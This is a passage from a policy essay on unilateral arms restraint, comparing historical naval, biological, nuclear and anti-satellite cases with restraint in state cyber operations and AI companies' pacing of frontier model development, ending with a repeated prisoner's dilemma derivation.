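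Germany slowed its naval building anyway. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and Germany's generals feared a war on two fronts. New laws in 1912 and 1913 enlarged the army, the second by more than 100,000 soldiers, and left less money for ships. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a British lead of 16 to ten, Churchill's 60 per cent margin. Stevenson's *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914* counts 1910 to 1914 among three periods of intense competition between armies on the Continent, so Germany was moving money from one arms race to another.

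Britain got out of the worst of its naval race with Germany by outbuilding a rival that needed its navy less. It could not have stopped first, because it imported much of its food by sea and a stronger German fleet could have starved it. Since both sides could count the ships, Germany could see that it was losing. By the History Learning Site's count, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17, or 59 per cent as many, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had planned. The calmer naval relationship did not prevent war, which came in 1914 over a quarrel in the Balkans. By then the naval race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

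### Three navies agree on a ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began planning another generation of battleships that none of them could easily afford. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and the US Congress was losing interest in paying for the ships it had approved in 1916.

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some old and others unfinished. He then named 19 British and 17 Japanese ships that should be scrapped too. The offer was conditional, so the United States risked nothing by making it. But because it was public and precise, the others could not easily give a vague reply.

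The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start any new battleships for ten years.

Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons because its naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At ten to seven, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, so on paper Japan could defend itself. At ten to six, the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size, which was large enough to attack under the planners' rule.

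American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. In late November they decoded an instruction that allowed the delegates to accept a ratio of ten to six as a last resort. Hughes held out for that ratio and got it. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet without strong bases nearby would struggle to attack Japan, so the concession gave Japan back some of the security it lost by accepting the ratio.

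The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them. A battleship took several years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval officers could often see, so other governments could discover cheating long before the ship was ready to fight.

The treaty did not end competition in cruisers, because it limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could have. Navies treated these maximums as targets and began building cruisers to match them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade and the Americans wanted equality with Britain. By 1930 Britain had built or begun 15 large cruisers and Japan 12. A second treaty, signed in London that year, limited the United States to 18 large cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12.

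The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held for 14 years. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. By then Japan had occupied Manchuria and wanted to dominate China, so it no longer preferred a mutual limit to a race. Japan could not outbuild the United States, which had several times its industrial output, but its leaders had stopped judging the treaty's ratio of Japanese to American battleship tonnage by whether it kept Japan safe.

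### Nixon gives up germs

By 1969 the United States had spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons, including anthrax and other bacteria that its forces could spray from aircraft. On 25 November President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He did not ask the Soviet Union for anything in return.

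The United States could give up biological weapons with little loss because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological weapons were also hard to use in battle, because they took days to make soldiers ill and a change of wind could carry them the wrong way. Because they were cheap, a nuclear power gained more from keeping them rare than from having them. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others argued that an American programme would teach poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction that the United States didn't need.

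In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

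In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

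The Soviet leaders' reasons for this are still uncertain. Some of them apparently could not believe the Americans had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence added to their doubt by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was still secretly working on such weapons. If so, one part of the American government was undermining the reassurance another part had offered. Soviet scientists and generals also had careers and budgets to protect. In Richardson's terms, the Soviet Union's reaction to American arms was close to zero, and the American cut did not slow the Soviet program.

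The American decision still made sense, because the country's nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack as well as its own germs would have. It kept a defensive programme in case deterrence failed. More than 180 countries have since joined the convention, and few have built biological weapons. But the Soviet programme endangered everyone, including Soviet citizens, and the United States could not end it by giving up its own weapons. Fermenters and freeze-dryers look much the same whether they make vaccine or anthrax, so outsiders could not see that the Soviet Union had not done the same.

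### Missiles that satellites can count

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads by the end of the 1960s, and both had begun to build defences against them. These defences could speed up the race, since a rival would need more warheads to do the same damage. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They also agreed that year to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. In 1974 they cut the limit on defence sites to one each.

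Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other with their own satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were looking for. This worked for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government first denied that it was a violation, admitted it in 1989 and then tore the radar down.

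The United States also gave up more than the treaty required. It finished its one permitted missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it a few months later, while the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States lost almost nothing, because the site's 100 interceptors could not have stopped an attack by more than a thousand missiles.

Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries took advantage of this, as the navies had done with cruisers, by putting several warheads on each missile. By the late 1980s each had more than 10,000 long-range warheads. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the best-informed studies of the Cold War also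 failed to find a tight link between one side's building and the other's.

The first treaty to make deep cuts came in 1991, when the Soviet Union was near collapse and both governments allowed inspectors to look at missiles on the ground. As Good Authority's *As New START expires, what’s next?* notes, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, by the figures in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). (It counted each bomber as one warhead, so the real numbers were somewhat higher.)

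By then the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. It withdrew in 2002, mainly because it feared missiles from countries such as North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* cites the withdrawal as one reason rivals built missiles that can manoeuvre around defences.

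In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in New START because of Western military support for Ukraine, but did not withdraw. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up, according to The Moscow Times (2026). New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving long-range nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. That day Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

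Little has replaced the treaty. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), which marked six months without it, reported that the two countries were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient" because the same countries have held such a dialogue, with Britain and France, since 2010. The next day, a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was still no basis for early disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

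Losing information may matter as much as losing the limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, expects each side to plan for the worst now that it knows less about the other's forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the loss of information began well before the treaty ended.

The treaties lasted while two countries of similar strength each had enough weapons to destroy the other and could check how many the other had. China makes a new agreement harder. If the United States, Russia and China each insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, all three could be satisfied only if they all had zero. The 1922 naval treaty avoided this problem because Japan accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States. China has far fewer warheads than either of its rivals and has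 so far refused to discuss limits while the gap remains.

### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, about 2,000 in total. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He acted without waiting for a treaty, but listed the matching steps he wanted from the Soviet Union.

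On 5 October 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev answered President George H. W. Bush's announced cuts to short-range nuclear weapons. He promised to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to remove such weapons from its ships. Historians call this exchange the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. It took eight days and covered more warheads than the treaty on long-range missiles that the two countries had signed in July 1991 after nine years of negotiation. Boris Yeltsin extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992.

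Bush could act alone because the weapons had become a burden. Nuclear shells had a range of a few dozen kilometres, so in a war they would have exploded in Germany, which had reunited the year before. NATO no longer faced a Soviet army about to attack across the border. The United States also kept its long-range weapons, which could deter a nuclear attack whatever Moscow did with its short-range ones.

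Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. Hardliners had tried to overthrow him in August, the Soviet republics were breaking away, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered among them. Both governments feared that some would fall into the wrong hands, and each wanted them back in guarded stores even if the other did nothing, so they were hardly in a prisoner's dilemma. Bush's announcement helped mostly by giving Gorbachev political cover to do quickly what he already had reason to do.

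Neither side arranged inspections. Russia later reported that it had made most of the cuts, but outsiders could not check, and American officials have since accused it of leaving some unfinished. They still estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States. As with biological weapons, the United States could tolerate this doubt because it did not need to match the weapons Russia might have kept.

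### A pledge about tests in space

A missile that hits a satellite breaks it into thousands of pieces, which can stay in orbit for decades and hit other satellites. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites this way. In November 2021 Russia shot down one of its own and created more than 1,800 pieces large enough to track. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised to stop conducting destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air.

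The US State Department said that many parties could verify the US commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). This is plausible because many countries and companies track objects in orbit, and the debris from a test shows that it happened and when. The same report counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, and the countries that carried them out could not have hidden any of them for long.

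The promise to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests also required little sacrifice. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a country can practise everything that matters by intercepting missiles, which are harder to hit than satellites because satellites follow predictable paths. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) notes that the pledge does not forbid building the weapons or using them in a war. The United States also depends heavily on its own satellites, so it benefits when any country creates less debris.

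Canada joined the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), which counts the United States as the seventh country. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on every country to make the same pledge. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States in making the pledge.

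So the pledge attracted only countries that had never run such a test, and the other three that had run one did not join. Russia objects partly on the grounds that the pledge suits the United States. Since 2004 it has promoted its own promise not to be the first to put weapons in space, which 37 countries had made by October 2025, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). That promise in turn suits Russia, because keeping it would hamper American plans for interceptors in orbit far more than any publicly known Russian plan. The foundation also cites evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

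The rivals' weapons programmes continue. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) mentions reports that China may have a new anti-satellite missile. It also finds that countries at war have so far used only methods that leave satellites intact, such as jamming their signals. The risk of debris may explain that restraint better than the pledge does, because Russia has refused the pledge and still has not shot down a satellite in its war with Ukraine.

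### The six cases compared

The states that stopped alone, in 1969, 1991 and 2022, all gave up something they could do without even if their rival kept it. The navies of 1922 needed battleships as long as anyone else had them, so they would only stop together. Visibility mattered most afterwards. States caught the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk because they could see it, but they were left guessing about Soviet biological weapons, which were easier to hide, for nearly two decades. Six well-known cases cannot prove a rule, and the rivals' politics also affected the results. Gorbachev matched cuts that he could have secretly ignored, while Russia rejected a pledge that everyone could have checked.

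| Case | Could rivals see the weapon? | Did a state need its own if its rival kept it? | Did the rival reciprocate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German battleships | Yes | Britain did; Germany needed its army more | No, Germany refused a pause but later slowed to pay for its army |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1936, while competition moved to cruisers |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | No, the United States had nuclear weapons | No, the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly built more |
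| Long-range missiles and defences, 1972–2026 | Silos and radars, but warheads only with inspectors | Missiles yes, small defences no | Yes, by treaty, until New START lapsed |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Hardly | No, both kept long-range weapons | Yes, within eight days, though nobody checked |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Yes, through the debris | No, other tests would do | Not Russia, China or India; 37 other countries joined |

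## What happens to a state that stops alone in cyberspace?

Arguments against stopping alone usually assume that the state disbands its cyber forces. They hold that the state becomes weaker and nobody follows, partly because rivals can't see that it has stopped. It loses a way of hitting back and much of its warning of attacks, and would need years to return. An understanding with one rival does nothing about dozens of others, and the state's own agencies will resist. These claims are all partly true, but they are much weaker against a state that only promises to leave power grids alone or gets more software flaws fixed.

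### Proving that nothing is there

A rival can watch a state scrap a battleship, but if the state stops hacking, the rival has little evidence of it except the absence of intrusions, and that evidence builds up slowly.

Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that American hackers have stopped, and that China would have a 20 per cent chance of catching them in any one year if they had not. A year without catching any would raise the analyst's confidence that they have stopped to 56 per cent. Five such years would raise it to 75 per cent, and ten to 90. The assumed 20 per cent chance of detection may be too high, since Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American networks for at least five years. If the chance were 50 per cent, five years without catching any would raise the analyst's confidence to 97 per cent. A state that has really stopped therefore benefits when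 its rival gets better at detecting intruders.

The calculation no longer holds if the United States gives up sabotage but goes on spying. China would keep finding American intruders, and each discovery would look like evidence that nothing had changed.

Some acts of restraint leave traces, such as a published patch. Secret programmes also leak. Edward Snowden's documents and the Shadow Brokers exposed a good deal of the NSA's work within four years of each other. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for about 16 years, so a rival would be unwise to rely on leaks to expose one.

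If a state benefits from stopping whether or not its rival stops too, the rival's doubts don't matter. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons made sense even though Moscow cheated. Likewise, a patch protects a state's hospitals whatever Beijing thinks of the motive behind it.

### Hitting back without hackers

Exploits can't stop each other the way tanks can. If the NSA knows of a flaw in Chinese software, that doesn't keep Chinese hackers out of an American port. A state therefore doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal, but if it stops, it loses the ability to retaliate in kind and to disrupt attackers on their own machines.

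A state that stops alone in cyberspace can still retaliate by other means. The Obama administration's 2011 strategy for cyberspace reserved the right to answer a hostile act with any necessary means, including military force. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election, the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, neither of which required an exploit. These measures did not end Russian hacking, but cyber forces have a poor record as deterrents too, since Craig found more attacks between rivals with greater capabilities.

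The ability to disrupt an opponent's operations is harder to replace. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. A state without offensive units could not have done this, though it could still have deleted Volt Typhoon's malware from American routers, as the FBI did.

Stopping alone is easier for the United States than for most countries, because it also has aircraft carriers and a currency that the world's banks depend on. Iran could not bomb the countries that attacked Natanz, but the Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco was cheap. A weak state that gives up its hackers may lose its only practical way to hurt a stronger one.

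### Losing sight of the attackers

A state that stopped breaking into foreign networks would lose a source of warning about attacks. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014. From there it watched the group attack the US State Department and, while the attack was under way, gave the Americans a warning that their own firewalls could not have provided.

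A state that gives up hacking still has other sources of warning. Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon by studying its own customers' systems, without breaking into anything in China. A law known as Section 702 also lets the United States order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. American officials said this material contributed to 59 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2022. Few other governments have companies of that reach under their own laws, so some countries would lose much more than others by giving up hacking.

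Most governments would keep spying and give up only sabotage, to avoid losing intelligence. But spying and sabotage rely on the same access to networks, so other states would see little change. The more spying continued, the less the restraint would reassure them.

### How long it takes to come back

Exploits expire, so a state that stops building them will soon have none. Smeets concluded in *A matter of time* that the short life of exploits favours great powers, because they can afford to keep replacing their tools.

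The same decay also limits how far ahead a rival can get. Suppose the rival develops 20 exploits a year and each lasts five years on average. Its arsenal levels off at 100, when it loses exploits as fast as it develops them. If a state that stopped has no exploits left and starts again at the same rate, it will have 63 after five years and 86 after ten. If exploits last only one year on average, the rival's arsenal levels off at 20, and the returning state has 19 after three years. The faster flaws get fixed, the less a state loses by pausing, so AI that finds and fixes flaws quickly makes stopping less harmful in this respect.

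This assumes that the returning state can produce 20 exploits a year from the day it restarts, but Smeets's work on cyber forces explains why it can't. It would first have to hire specialists who can earn more at private companies, rebuild its cyber ranges and relearn how to plan an operation. If 15 per cent of its staff leave each year and it replaces no one, fewer than half of the original staff remain after five years. Regaining access to particular targets may take longest.

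AI shortens some of this recovery. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range without a team of experts. A government that kept its defenders and had access to such a model could, within weeks, regain a general ability to break into networks. Rebuilding five years of unnoticed access to a rival's water system would take longer, as would regaining the judgement to know when using that access would be a mistake.

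### Many rivals and no single bargain

A state that stops alone can still be attacked. Sutton named four hostile states, but some 40 have carried out cyberattacks, and criminals will not sign an agreement to stop. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and poses little threat to other countries. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti encrypted its finance ministry's files and demanded millions of dollars. Costa Rica's new president declared a national emergency the following month, and a second gang then attacked the public health service.

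Offensive forces would probably not have helped. A year earlier, criminals had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American east coast, even though the United States had the largest cyber command in the world. The FBI and Cyber Command later helped force another gang, REvil, offline, so such forces can act against criminals after an attack.

The number of attackers is a serious obstacle to a treaty, because a pact between Washington and Beijing leaves Moscow and the Conti ransomware gang free to carry on. It is a much weaker reason for a state not to report software flaws on its own, since no rival has to agree and each fix works against every attacker. A state that keeps a flaw secret to use against one or two enemies leaves itself exposed to all attackers.

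### Resistance at home

Agencies whose work is hacking will argue for continuing it, as Tirpitz argued for battleships. American commanders would also object to stopping, since Sutton has said that demand for cyber operations far exceeds supply. Contractors have had more to lose from a halt since August 2026, when the White House authorised private companies to join offensive operations.

Software companies, banks and hospitals, by contrast, gain when flaws are fixed. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of hoarding them. These groups' natural ally in Washington is CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. But Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that layoffs had left CISA understaffed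 and that it had suffered from uncertain leadership and repeated government shutdowns. To shift from attack to defence, the US government would have to rebuild CISA.

### What a pledge costs

A law-abiding state gives up nothing by promising not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, because the laws of war already forbid attacking them. It gives up more by promising to spare power grids, because that rules out the kind of cyberattack the United States may have used to cut power in Caracas in January 2026. But if physical attacks alone caused those power cuts, such a promise would have taken little away from the United States there.

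The clearest case of a state trying to stop alone is President Obama's January 2014 directive, which barred American agencies from collecting foreign companies' secrets to give American firms an advantage. The United States gave up very little, since its officials said they had never done this. China made a matching promise in September 2015, but only after American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers and Washington had threatened sanctions, so the American example can't explain much of China's decision. Lohn remembers the optimism of that period but now sees little sign that China holds back on principle.

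In early 2025 several news organisations reported that Hegseth had ordered Cyber Command to stop planning operations against Russia while Trump sought a settlement in Ukraine. The Pentagon denied it, and a Republican congressman, Don Bacon, later said the pause had lasted one day. An outsider could not have learned much about Russian behaviour from a one-day pause. A state also can't reassure a rival with a pause that its own government denies.

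### What reporting more flaws costs

In Moore and colleagues' game, a state does better by reporting flaws, even if its rival does not, once the harm from leaving them open passes a threshold. But attackers can use a fix to work out what to attack, and they may do so before users receive it.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) measured how quickly AI can turn security fixes into attacks. The browser Firefox is open source, so its security fixes can become public before the next version ships. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. At that price, a rival could turn a hundred fixes into attacks for about $100,000.

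A rough calculation shows when reporting a flaw still makes a country's own users safer. Suppose users install each fix 30 days after it becomes public and attackers need one day to exploit the flaw. Reporting it then exposes users for 29 days. If the state instead keeps the flaw secret for 6.9 years, the average life that Ablon and Bogart found, the chance that an outsider finds it is about a third. If one finder in ten is hostile and uses the flaw for the rest of that time, users face 42 days of exposure on average. The chance that a friendly finder publishes a fix, which users again install late, adds another nine. Secrecy therefore exposes users for 51 days on average, compared with 29 for reporting. If users take 60 days to install fixes, both options expose them for about 60 days.

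A state that wants to report more flaws should first make sure that people install patches promptly. Developers could also keep their fixes out of public view until the update ships. Lohn adds that whoever finds the flaws may have to write and test the patches, and give overloaded maintainers more than the customary 90 days' notice. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public that people in the industry called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain on response teams as a sign that the system was working.

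Some governments have tried withdrawing in part. The United States has favoured disclosing software flaws in its published rules since 2017, and Britain published its own procedure in 2018. Neither policy led a rival to do the same. China's later 48-hour reporting rule gave its agencies early access to flaws that others had found.

### What disbanding costs

No government has publicly disbanded its offensive cyber units, so any estimate of the effect has to come from a model. The Pentagon's 2025 budget request included about $6.4 billion for cyber operations, or 0.75 per cent of the roughly $850 billion total. If these operations are worth ten times what they cost, which is generous given their record in wars so far, giving them up would cut the effective strength of the American military by 7.5 per cent.

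In the contest over a prize worth 100, two equal rivals each spend 25 and expect to gain 25. After the cut, the disarming state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 48 per cent, and its expected gain falls from 25 to about 23.3. Its rival gains about two. The loss is real but far from a defeat, and it would be smaller if the state spent the savings on something else. This estimate covers only fighting. A state that also closed its spying units would lose intelligence, whatever its rival did.

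The figures would be different for North Korea, which uses hackers to steal money and has few other ways to reach its enemies. States with powerful conventional forces could disband their cyber units most easily, but their commanders also have the most plans for using those units.

### Companies that held back

AI companies have recently tried several kinds of restraint on their own, and the results are relevant to states because these companies' models can find software flaws and break into networks. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before attackers had anything comparable.

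This created a new risk of theft. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. Anthropic, which was also overwhelmed by the number of flaws, held a backlog of thousands that were still unfixed, and a thief would want those as much as the model. A state that keeps its exploits but promises not to use them runs the same risk, as the Shadow Brokers leak showed.

Competitors kept developing their own systems. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, by June OpenAI had made a more capable and more permissive cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests. The security firm Aisle claimed that its system also outperformed Mythos in several tests. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models.

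In September Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps to slow the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic unconditionally to only one of them, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The other two needed agreement between companies or governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just individual companies slowing down when they saw fit.

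Then in November Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve security around the model and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this and other voluntary steps as a demonstration to the rest of the industry. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese companies, and about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

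The company also held back new models from general release until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic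 kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

A delay this mild sacrifices little and achieves little, much like a state's decision to postpone one operation while its hackers go on training. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, though shares move for many reasons in a single morning.

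### How fast the followers catch up

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Estimates of how far they trail the best American models depend on what the tester measures.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares models on a set of hacking tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses general scores and counts the days since a closed model first reached the same level.

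| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn, April 2026 | Chinese models in general | About six months |
| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser, June 2026 | Chinese models in general | Six to nine months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | Four to seven months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | Six to seven months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general scores | 93 days |

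Lags in hacking ability seem to be longer than lags in general ability. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent for cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor closed much of that gap within months. On three new ranges, it matched what Anthropic had in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November, giving anyone access to a level of skill that had been near the frontier about five months earlier. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

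According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot said that it had also held back, by measuring its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing it before releasing the weights. This is the closest thing to a matching step from a Chinese competitor, but the only evidence for it is Moonshot's own statement, and nothing shows that American restraint prompted it. The model still did well on the ranges, which test a whole intrusion and not just writing exploits.

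Followers may depend on the leaders more than these lags suggest. Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training copies on the output of American models, according to Lohn. A model is harder to copy when the public can't use it, so if copying explains much of the catching up, followers should slow down once the leader withholds its best models. In Richardson's terms, k would then be well above zero. The institute's finding that the lag in hacking has broadly held since July neither confirms nor rules this out.

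### What carries over to states

A leader that pauses for less time than its lead stays ahead. That applies to the United States, if it leads in finding software flaws, at least as well as to Anthropic. A five-month lead also gives defenders five months to repair software, after which attackers will have the same tools whether or not the leader pauses. A pause is most useful if owners install the fixes within that time.

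The one step Anthropic took alone and without conditions also seems to have spread. Amodei reports that the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar evaluators across the industry. A government can require, or at least press, American companies to admit inspectors, but no one can do the same to the NSA and its Chinese counterparts, and neither side would give foreign inspectors the access of an employee.

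Restraint is also easier for companies than for states because caution can attract employees, customers and investors. Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices and gave that reason to the companies they turned down. A state that stops hacking does not win over its rival's hackers, and its citizens may never learn of the attacks its restraint prevented.

Even Anthropic has refused to stop AI development alone. Amodei calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. This closely resembles the usual argument against a state leaving a cyber arms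 race by itself.

Lifland would take the risk. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the United States to bargain hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause would set the leader back much more than a six-week delay in training, so it would give a rival stronger evidence of the leader's intentions.

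Anthropic's delay doesn't test that idea, because it is short, leaves research running and ends in January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. But endorsing a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice for a competitor than delaying its own next model.

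## When does mutual restraint hold?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both sides arm. But rivals in cyberspace face the same choice every year, and a state that breaks an understanding today may lose its benefits for a long time. That prospect can deter both sides from cheating if they care enough about the future and can detect violations in time.

### How patient each side must be

Game theorists use w, a number from 0 to 1, to measure how much the next round counts compared with this one. If w is 0.9, a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today. Leaders have a low w if they are impatient or expect mutual restraint to collapse soon anyway.

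Suppose each state holds back until its rival arms, and then arms for good. While both hold back, each gets R in every round. The next round counts for w, the one after for w², and so on, so the total is R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cheating doesn't pay if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

which simplifies to

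w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

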